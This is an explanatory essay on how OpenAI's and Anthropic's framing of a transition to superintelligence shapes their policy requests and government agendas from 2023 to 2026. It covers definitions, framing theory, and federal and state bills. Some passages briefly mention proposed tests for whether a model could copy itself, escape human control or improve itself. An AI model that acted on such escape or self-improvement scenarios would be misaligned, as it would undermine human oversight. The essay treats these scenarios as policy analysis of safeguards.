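# How AI developers' framing of a transition to superintelligence shapes policy agendas

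## What superintelligence means and how framing can shape policy

Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies that build leading AI systems believe the world has begun to move towards it, and they recommend policies to governments in response. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published policy ideas that ranged from a public wealth fund to a four-day working week. It justified them in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) by saying that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for mandatory technical testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), modelled on aircraft testing.

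People read AI companies' policy proposals in two ways. The companies may see what their own laboratories are producing, believe that a great change is close, and try to work out what governments should do about it. Or they may be telling the story that best serves their business. Both can be true of the same document. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Noema Magazine editor Nathan Gardels warned readers to expect self-interest in whatever Big Tech proposes, but praised OpenAI's paper as more comprehensive than anything public policymakers had produced. Judging how much of each motive is present requires some agreement on terms, and "superintelligence" is hard to define.

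### Four definitions and one system

The oldest definition of superintelligence still in regular use comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes this as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one.

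Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, loosened the condition a little in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom also allowed for a collective superintelligence, a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system.

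Amodei prefers a similar collective picture. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he avoided the common term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because he dislikes it, and wrote instead of "powerful AI". He meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. He summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the "country of geniuses" as another name for superintelligence. This is fair for the whole population of copies, though Amodei's definition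 requires less of a single copy than Bostrom's does.

OpenAI's wording of April 2026 differs from all of these. The Decoder reported in *Less work, equal pay* that the company means AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. Katherine Forrest and Scott Caravello described this as new in *Superintelligence Status Report*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, and Forrest remarked that the definition of superintelligence keeps rising as people raise their definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's wording, every better model also strengthens the people it has to beat, so the threshold rises as AI improves.

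Definitions of superintelligence are so far apart that whether Claude had reached it in November 2026 depends on which one is used. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kai Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several such checks the next day and confirmed the proof.

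Claude was not superintelligent by Good's definition when it produced the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, including these. Bostrom's definition is slightly looser because it requires superiority in virtually all domains, but success in one domain cannot establish that, even if many people regard it as the summit of intellectual work. Claude comes closest to meeting Amodei's definition, which includes proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do. Claude has now proved the most famous one available. However, the same sentence of Amodei's definition also mentions writing extremely good novels, and the proof is not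 evidence of that ability.

OpenAI's definition gives the strangest result. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. By this account, the proof is the work of a very clever human with AI assistance. OpenAI's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform such people even when they have that assistance, so Claude alone would have to outperform Alpöge working with Claude.

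Some people in the industry have said that superintelligence has arrived or is arriving without defining it. The Dutch site GeenStijl, in *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026), quotes Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, as saying "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." It also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had the same proof in mind but wrote that superintelligence "is arriving".

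### Possible, near, under way

The phrase "transition to superintelligence" implies that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, and that the transition has already begun. These three claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject another.

Good's argument about machines that design machines is about whether superintelligence is possible, not when it will arrive. Good also wrote that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that logs such forecasts, lists the prediction as closed and wrong. The failed forecast does not refute the argument, since superintelligence could be possible but arrive later than Good expected. The argument also never supported the forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei separated the questions of possibility and timing, noting that many people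 doubt powerful AI will come soon and some doubt that it will come at all.

The argument that superintelligence is near rests mostly on extrapolation. AI systems have improved fairly steadily as developers trained them with more computing power, and Amodei argued in January 2026 that if the trend continued, which he called "not certain", AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He wrote that powerful AI could arrive in as little as one or two years but might take considerably longer. People who do not sell AI models have reached similar views. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, forecasts "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. Commercial interest therefore cannot fully explain why people hold this belief, although it may explain why a company puts it at the front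 of a policy paper.

The claim that the transition is under way is the newest and the hardest to state precisely. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI's evidence is that its leading systems have moved from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, with projects of several months next if progress continues. Amodei instead points to a feedback loop in which AI writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up the building of the next AI. In its advanced form, this loop is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Yet on the day OpenAI released its paper, Bloomberg Government wrote in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) that superintelligence "does not currently exist".

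The two statements are compatible, because a process can begin long before its product exists. But longer tasks and faster coding, which are evidence of progress, are evidence of a transition to superintelligence only if the progress continues to that point, and this is what the claim of nearness was supposed to establish. A sceptic can accept every figure OpenAI gives about its present systems and still think that they will lead only to very good office software. The Riemann proof makes that position harder to hold than it was in April, at least for work that a computer can check, but it does not establish that progress will continue to superintelligence.

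The distinction matters to governments because each claim supports a different response. If superintelligence is merely possible, research is a reasonable response. If it is near, officials should have plans ready. If it is under way, delay is already harmful, so a company that wants action this year has good reason to prefer this last claim.

### What a frame does

In communication research, framing means choosing one true description over another. In *Framing* (1993), the standard account, Robert Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", where salient means easier to notice, understand or remember. According to Entman, frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a text need not contain all four. In his example, American news coverage that used the cold war frame treated certain foreign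 civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression as atheistic and recommended support for the other side.

OpenAI's 2026 paper contains all four, judging by the long passages Gardels quotes. It presents the problem as a set of opportunities and risks that existing institutions cannot manage, and the cause as the arrival of superintelligence. The moral judgement is that if a few people control AI and take its benefits, "we will have failed to deliver on its promise". The proposed remedy is an industrial policy more ambitious than the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s.

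What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. These passages treat superintelligence like the weather, as something society must prepare for. One could equally say that it is caused by a handful of firms, including OpenAI, that have chosen to build it. That description suggests a different remedy, a limit on how fast those firms may proceed, which does not appear in The Decoder's detailed list of the paper's proposals. The list does include audits for the most powerful models and plans for containing dangerous ones, so OpenAI did not leave out danger. Entman describes the same effect in the American debate before the Gulf War, when elites argued over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone in the news proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

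Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which wording alone reversed the majority's choice. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. With the programmes described this way, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that option, 22 per cent chose it.

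That is a large effect, but it was measured in subjects who had read a single paragraph about an invented disease. Officials who deal with AI have other sources, advisers and settled opinions. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, who bring their own mental categories. The effect may last longer when a frame becomes part of the standard vocabulary. Entman observed that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks sounding less credible or not being understood. The US executive branch's replacement of "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in September 2026 could have this kind of effect.

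### How a subject reaches government

A policy agenda is the set of problems and remedies that officials are seriously considering at a given time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues reach the agenda, drawing on about 250 interviews with people in and around US health and transport policy. He found that the process consists of three largely independent streams running at the same time, rather than an orderly sequence from problem to solution.

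In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often because a statistic worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, companies and pressure groups circulate proposals, sometimes for years, and those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and the balance of organised interests. Occasionally the three streams meet, opening what Kingdon called a policy window. He called the people who wait for one with a proposal ready policy entrepreneurs.

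The transition framing mainly affects which problems get recognized, by turning a condition (models improve every few months) into a problem that demands a public response. Companies can also supply proposals, but they have much less influence over elections or the public mood. Kingdon observed that proposals are often older than the problems their supporters attach them to, so a company may have wanted a measure long before it could cite superintelligence as a reason. He also distinguished the agenda from the alternatives, the options officials choose among, so a company can get its subject discussed and still see the government choose somebody else's proposal.

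### Two meanings of "shapes", and the trouble with dates

Saying that a framing shapes policy may mean that it determines what a company asks for, because its leaders believe that superintelligence is coming and make requests based on that belief. It may also mean that the framing determines what a government considers. These are separate questions, because a company's influence on government need not depend on whether its leaders believe what they say.

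Dates alone are not enough to answer either question. Suppose a company starts talking about superintelligence in March and asks for a law in June. The belief may have led to the request, but the company may equally have wanted the law all along and looked for a reason, or a new model or a rival's move may have prompted both. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, in *马斯克回应"黎曼猜想"或被AI攻克* (2026), Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, one day before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, and outsiders suspected a publicity motive. Alpöge called the timing bad. The sequence is equally consistent with a planned promotion and with a mathematician announcing a result when he had it.

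Timing is also weak evidence that a company's framing influenced a government. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a report of 4 June 2026 in which Anthropic warned of progress towards recursive self-improvement. A little over a week later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns that it did not define, and the order led to a public dispute with Anthropic, which suggests that officials were not carrying out the company's wishes. Better evidence of influence would be an official text that includes a distinctive feature of a company's proposal, or testimony from the officials who made the decision.

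The usual worry about company influence is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. It can result from lobbying, from staff moving between companies and agencies, or from officials who depend on an industry for expertise gradually adopting its view of the subject. OpenAI anticipated this charge. In the passage of its paper that Gardels reproduces, the company calls for regulation "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture" but to protect children and national security and to encourage innovation. This statement is little evidence either way, because capture depends on what a rule does once it is in force.

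### Four questions for any proposal

Since neither dates nor declarations are enough, it helps to put the same four questions to every proposal, whichever company makes it.

1. Would the proposal stand without the premise? OpenAI's demand that data centres pay their own way on energy would make sense if AI never improved again. For a measure of this kind the talk of superintelligence may add attention or urgency, but it does not supply the reason.
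2. What would it cost or give the company? The comparison has to include rivals, because a fixed expense that a large firm barely notices can keep a small one out of the market. A costly request is better evidence of belief than a profitable one, though firms also pay for good reputations and to head off stricter rules.
3. What did the company lobby for at the same time? Publishing a paper is cheap, and money spent on bills and candidates is a better guide to priorities. Critics made this comparison at once in OpenAI's case, as Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, reported.
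4. Who took up the wording, and who took up the remedy? Officials can repeat a company's phrase in speeches and ignore what it asked for. They can also adopt the measure for reasons of their own and never mention superintelligence.

Suppose a hypothetical company, Halden, has yearly revenue of $10 billion. It announces that the transition to superintelligence has begun and asks for a law requiring every developer of a large model to pay $20 million for an outside safety test before release. Testing whether a model helps criminals break into computers is worthwhile today, even if the transition has not begun. The case for testing whether a model could escape human control and improve itself depends much more on Halden's claim. The fee is 0.2 per cent of Halden's revenue but half that of a competitor earning $40 million a year, so Halden would probably gain more from the law than it would lose.

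In the same month, Halden's lobbyists support a bill to cancel state laws that would have made the company liable for harm its models cause. Together, the two requests would leave Halden with lighter obligations than the testing proposal alone suggests. A minister then uses Halden's wording in a speech about "the transition to superintelligence", but the government's budget funds data centres and not the safety test Halden proposed. The record is about equally consistent with Halden acting from sincere belief and from self-interest. A request that hurt Halden more than its competitors, and that made sense only if superintelligence were close, would be some evidence of sincere belief.

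## OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests to government, 2023 to 2025

A company's belief that superintelligence is coming evidently does not determine which policies it requests. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that powerful AI models should need a licence. In March 2025 OpenAI still said that AI was catching up with human intelligence, but it asked the White House for a voluntary federal scheme and for protection from state laws on the most powerful models. Anthropic also said AI was catching up and predicted when it would do so, but it asked the White House for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing.

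### Licences and inspectors, 2023

Sam Altman testified on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should also be able to take a licence away. He told Senator John Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and that independent experts should audit the results.

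Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with the Senate to regulate them, but the companies at the hearing wanted different kinds of regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, and when Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said "I don't think so". Altman was asking for more regulation than IBM was. GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models. OpenAI was one of them and would have had to comply, but a licence requirement would also have made it harder for new competitors to enter.

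Superintelligence hardly came up at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He called GPT-4, his company's newest model, "a tool, not a creature". Altman's case for licensing depended on models becoming more powerful, but he did not say how powerful or how soon.

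OpenAI made that claim six days later in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI could "conceivably" exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

OpenAI's May 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" argued that the leading developers would need to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that many of them would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast the best models improved each year. The post also expected the world to need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover every project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems,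 require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict their deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law. The authority would deal with existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival, and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Finally, researchers would have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the post called an open research question.

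The nuclear comparison depends on computing power being scarce and visible, as uranium is. Altman had told the Senate that American influence over the chip supply chain made international standards workable. But the post also said that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year and that the number of groups building it is growing fast. It cited these trends to argue that stopping development would take "something like a global surveillance regime". The same trends would also make inspection harder, because a fixed threshold of computing power misses more capable systems as developers learn to do more with the same amount.

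"Governance of superintelligence" proposed that companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" should need no licence or audit. It placed the systems of 2023 below that threshold and described their risks as similar to those of other internet technologies. The scheme would therefore not have burdened the products OpenAI was selling. The exemption would also have protected small competitors, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI simply wanted to shut them out. A limit on the growth of the best models would have hurt whichever company was in front, because others could catch up, and in 2023 OpenAI had a good claim to be in front. Suggesting a limit that would have hurt its own position is some evidence of sincere belief, but the evidence is weak because the proposal had no number, date or draft law attached.

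### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

A month after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed what OpenAI had wanted from the EU's AI Act, using European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. The law put strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight on "high risk" systems. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that its general-purpose models did not belong in that category. The company wrote that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although people could put it to high-risk uses.

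OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work, because it thought a separate duty to label AI content was enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment, and it gave providers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME that OpenAI got what it asked for.

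OpenAI got the result it wanted but may not have caused it, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. The white paper came eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before ChatGPT, so the documents do not show OpenAI contradicting itself within the same month. A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI had been commenting on an early draft. The two positions are also compatible if the light rules apply to present systems and the strict ones to future systems.

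Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now objected that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. An unnamed Commission source similarly said that at a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI gave much more detail about the rules it wanted for systems that did not yet exist.

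### Two submissions in one week

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March and OpenAI on 13 March.

Anthropic gave a more definite timeline than OpenAI. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI, which it defined in Amodei's terms as a country of geniuses in a datacentre, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a public summary of the submission, it made a stronger claim, saying "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has only just begun.

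Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote in the company's submission that American industry "approaches" AGI, but he gave no date for OpenAI's own technology. The only deadline he mentioned was for China, whose Communist Party he described as "determined to overtake us by 2030". The submission does not use the word "superintelligence".

Lehane explained why OpenAI expected progress to continue. The company's first principle is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources required, so if one step takes ten times the resources, three steps take a thousand times. On its own, this is a reason to stop spending at some point. But OpenAI also believes that the value of intelligence rises faster than exponentially as intelligence rises linearly.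 Exponential growth in value would offset the logarithm, making value a fixed power of the resources. If value grows faster than that, the return on each additional dollar eventually rises. The economic case for ever larger data centres depends on both relationships. OpenAI says it has measured the first over many orders of magnitude, but it offers the second as a belief.

The two companies' main requests were as follows.

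| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Shield companies in a voluntary federal scheme from state rules on frontier models | No request |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | No request |
| Chip exports | Keep the ban on China and lift limits on friendly countries | Stop sales of the H20 chip to China and check smaller orders elsewhere |
| Energy | Speed up permits and support construction with tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees | Speed up permits and add 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 |
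| Testing | Offer voluntary federal testing | Build federal capacity to test any powerful model and require tests if evidence shows serious risk |
| Government use | Approve and buy AI faster, and fund custom models for national security | Add AI wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video |

**State laws and testing.** OpenAI proposed an exchange in which companies would share information about risks and capabilities with a federal office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, and federal preemption, meaning national law would override state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and named California's SB 1047 as an example of what he wanted overridden.

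This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position in 2023, when it wanted to exempt weaker models and regulate the strongest ones. It was now seeking relief from state laws about the strongest models, without offering to accept a compulsory national rule in their place. A company can reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. Even Marcus, a critic of the industry, had warned the Senate that different rules in Missouri and California could force companies to train separate models.

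Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, and to develop tests for national security risks. It accepted that developers "like Anthropic" should have to run such tests if evidence of critical risks appeared, and it supplied some of that evidence. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at parts of biological weapons development, and R1, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons. Such testing makes sense whether or not AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" is coming. It would also have required little extra work from Anthropic, which was already testing its models with the institute.

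**Copyright.** In 2023 Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to promise not to train on musicians' work without their consent. He made no such promise, but he said that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used". OpenAI's 2025 submission criticised the European Union for letting rights holders opt out of AI training, although opting out is a form of control. OpenAI faced copyright claims and had a financial interest in free training data. Anthropic's silence on copyright is not evidence of greater restraint, because a favourable reading of fair use would help every company that trains on copyrighted text, whether or not it asked for one.

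**Chip exports.** A January 2025 rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips countries in the middle tier could buy. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier and no national limits on computing power there. Lehane discussed the plan in terms of the "total addressable market", a business term for everyone who could become a customer.

Anthropic wanted to tighten the same rule, which let a buyer in a middle-tier country order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. It feared that smugglers would use such orders to supply China. It also wanted to stop sales of the H20, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The H20 was worse than the H100 at initial training but very good at generating text, which had become an important part of training models to reason. These measures would mostly have hurt chip makers and the Chinese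 laboratories that Anthropic competes with.

**Energy and government use.** The companies disagreed least on the requests that would benefit them most directly. Anthropic projected that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and warned that American developers might move abroad without enough power. Its target of 50 gigawatts depends on the forecast of powerful AI more than anything else in either document, since nobody would need so much electricity if models stopped improving with size. The case for selling AI to government doesn't depend on that forecast. OpenAI complained that security approval for federal cloud software took 12 to 18 months, and suggested a faster path for vendors meeting criteria that could include having a model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark. OpenAI would easily meet that criterion, unlike many smaller vendors.

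### The argument from competition with China

Both companies cited China throughout, and Meyer (2025) highlighted OpenAI's use of it in the Fortune article *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. OpenAI argued, roughly, that AGI is near and that whoever leads in it will decide whether the world gets democratic or authoritarian AI. It said DeepSeek's R1 shows that the American lead is small. It also argued that state laws and copyright claims shrink that lead further because they bind American companies much more than Chinese ones, and that the federal government should remove them.

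This argument relies heavily on AGI being near. A lead of a few months is worth little in ordinary software, but it could matter enormously if AI is about to overtake people. Lehane wrote that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements", but he did not estimate how much time or money American developers would lose. Without an estimate, the same reasoning counts against almost any rule that China does not share. OpenAI extended it to environmental review, suggesting a national security waiver for AI infrastructure. Lehane went furthest on copyright, writing that if Chinese developers have free access to data and Americans lack fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This ignores the possibility that American companies would pay for licences and carry on.

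In 2023 OpenAI's leaders thought that superintelligence might threaten human survival whoever built it. The 2025 submission instead describes the dangers as misuse, espionage and Chinese control. If the earlier worry was right, building superintelligence first would solve only part of the problem, and hurrying to do so could make the rest worse.

Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same rivalry. It wanted to slow China down by denying it chips, and said existing controls had already held back America's competitors. If so, the United States could regulate somewhat more at home, and OpenAI's case for removing regulation is much less urgent. But R1 complicates Anthropic's claim, because a Chinese company produced a strong model despite those controls. OpenAI rated R1 as at best equal to several American models, which is consistent with either view.

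Graham had already raised competition with China at the first hearing, and Altman had replied that standards with "global effect" were needed. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing about beating China and, Fortune (2025) reported, stressed that badly considered regulation must not slow American AI down. Between the two hearings, the government had changed more than the technology. OpenAI's submission opens with a line from President Trump's executive order on AI "dominance", and Anthropic used the same word in its first sentence. The companies seem to have taken this framing from the government.

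### What reached the Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, contained proposals that both companies could support. MeriTalk reported that the plan supported exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies, which is close to what OpenAI wanted. In its response, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and listed faster energy permits, more federal use of AI, and national security testing by the renamed AI Safety Institute.

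OpenAI got a weaker version of its request on state laws. The plan could not preempt them because that takes an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its submission. The Senate had recently voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*. The plan instead told agencies to consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, in a passage quoted in the Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'*. Governing noted that the plan still left states some room to pass AI laws.

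Other requests failed. The plan contained no recommendation on copyright. Anthropic regretted that the plan did not do more to make developers publish their safety tests, a requirement that would have added little work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had voluntary safety frameworks. The administration had also just reversed its position and decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China. Anthropic objected publicly, a small but real sacrifice because it hoped to have the government as a customer. It also restated its opposition to a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, calling it "too blunt an instrument", although it too would have preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

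The number of matches is a poor measure of each company's influence, because many others asked for the same things and the outcome doesn't show whose request mattered. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the White House received 8,755 comments. Just Security found that the submissions it reviewed converged on energy, preemption, export controls and AI adoption, and that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had complained about the patchwork of state laws, as OpenAI had.

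The companies had also shaped their requests to suit the administration. Anthropic commended it for making energy supply a priority from its first day, and OpenAI endorsed financing ideas that it said the administration had "already proposed". A plan that contains such measures may only reflect views the White House already held.

Similar wording in the plan and the companies' submissions would be better evidence of borrowing. Anthropic's response describes the plan as directing the budget office to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles", and the same words appear in Anthropic's March submission. But Anthropic wrote both documents, so the repetition doesn't show whether the White House borrowed from Anthropic. Borrowing might also have left no trace, because OpenAI's submission carried a notice allowing the government to reuse its contents without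 attribution.

### Two views of AI and what OpenAI drew from them

OpenAI connected its requests to its forecasts more openly in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), which describes two schools of thought. One holds that AI is a "normal technology", a view associated with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and that society will adapt to it as it did to the printing press and the internet. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen.

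OpenAI wrote that conventional policy should work if AI is a normal technology. In that case, it said, governments should promote innovation, protect the privacy of people's conversations with AI, and work with companies to prevent misuse. Most developers, and nearly all uses of AI at about the level of late 2025, should face minimal new regulation and certainly no "50-state patchwork". If superintelligence is coming, OpenAI said, governments should still do most of these things but also take more inventive measures. Companies would probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, and with bodies such as their AI safety institutes, on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

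The distinction is useful, and few company documents state so plainly that different forecasts call for different policies. But ordinary legislation has little use under either forecast, since new rules are mostly unnecessary if AI is normal and "typical regulation" can't be expected to do much if it is not. The company said that accountability to public institutions mattered most, yet in the more dangerous case it described that accountability as cooperation with executive agencies and stated no role for legislatures or the states. It also left out the inspectorate proposed in 2023, which would have had the power to audit companies and restrict what they deploy.

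OpenAI kept the exemption for present systems even as those systems changed a great deal. In 2023 the exemption covered GPT-4. By November 2025 OpenAI was applying it to models at about the level of that time, and said its best systems could beat the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions and seemed more like 80 per cent of the way to an AI researcher than 20 per cent. If "today's technology" always falls below the threshold, the strict rules never apply. OpenAI allowed a few exceptions, and it may have been right that the models of 2025 needed little new law, but it named no capability at which its answer would change.

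The closest OpenAI came was to write that, as AI systems approached recursive self-improvement, the world might have to decide whether the whole field should slow down to study them. OpenAI did not seem to think the decision was urgent. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The Riemann proof exceeded that forecast within a year. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

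## State AI laws and campaign money, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's 2025 federal proposals did not specify a capability at which strict rules should begin. Meanwhile, state legislators were writing bills that did set thresholds, along with duties and fines. OpenAI opposed the first of the four main bills, California's SB 1047, in 2024, and endorsed the last, Illinois's SB 315, in 2026. Anthropic's position changed less, from lukewarm approval of SB 1047 to early support for SB 315.

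| Bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Take reasonable care against mass-casualty harm, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Full duties above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Law since September 2025 |
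| New York RAISE Act, final version | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Law since December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Law since July 2026 |

The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Few if any models had been trained with 10^26 operations when California debated SB 1047, so the bill was mainly about future systems, which OpenAI in 2023 had wanted governments to regulate.

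### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have let California's attorney general sue developers who failed to take reasonable care. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the security risks of frontier AI were a federal matter. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta, which let anyone download its models, objected that developers could be held responsible for what other people did with modified copies.

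Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, including one to stop the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions, which softened the bill. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. This support was faint, but it still put Anthropic at odds with its largest competitors.

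Wiener pointed out that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any of SB 1047's provisions. OpenAI objected to the state, rather than the federal government, doing the regulating. That position is reasonable, but anyone who holds it should want an equally strict federal law. Seven months after the letter, OpenAI instead asked the White House for a voluntary scheme. Altman's forecasts had not become more cautious during those months. On 23 September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 six days later, arguing that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller but equally dangerous models.

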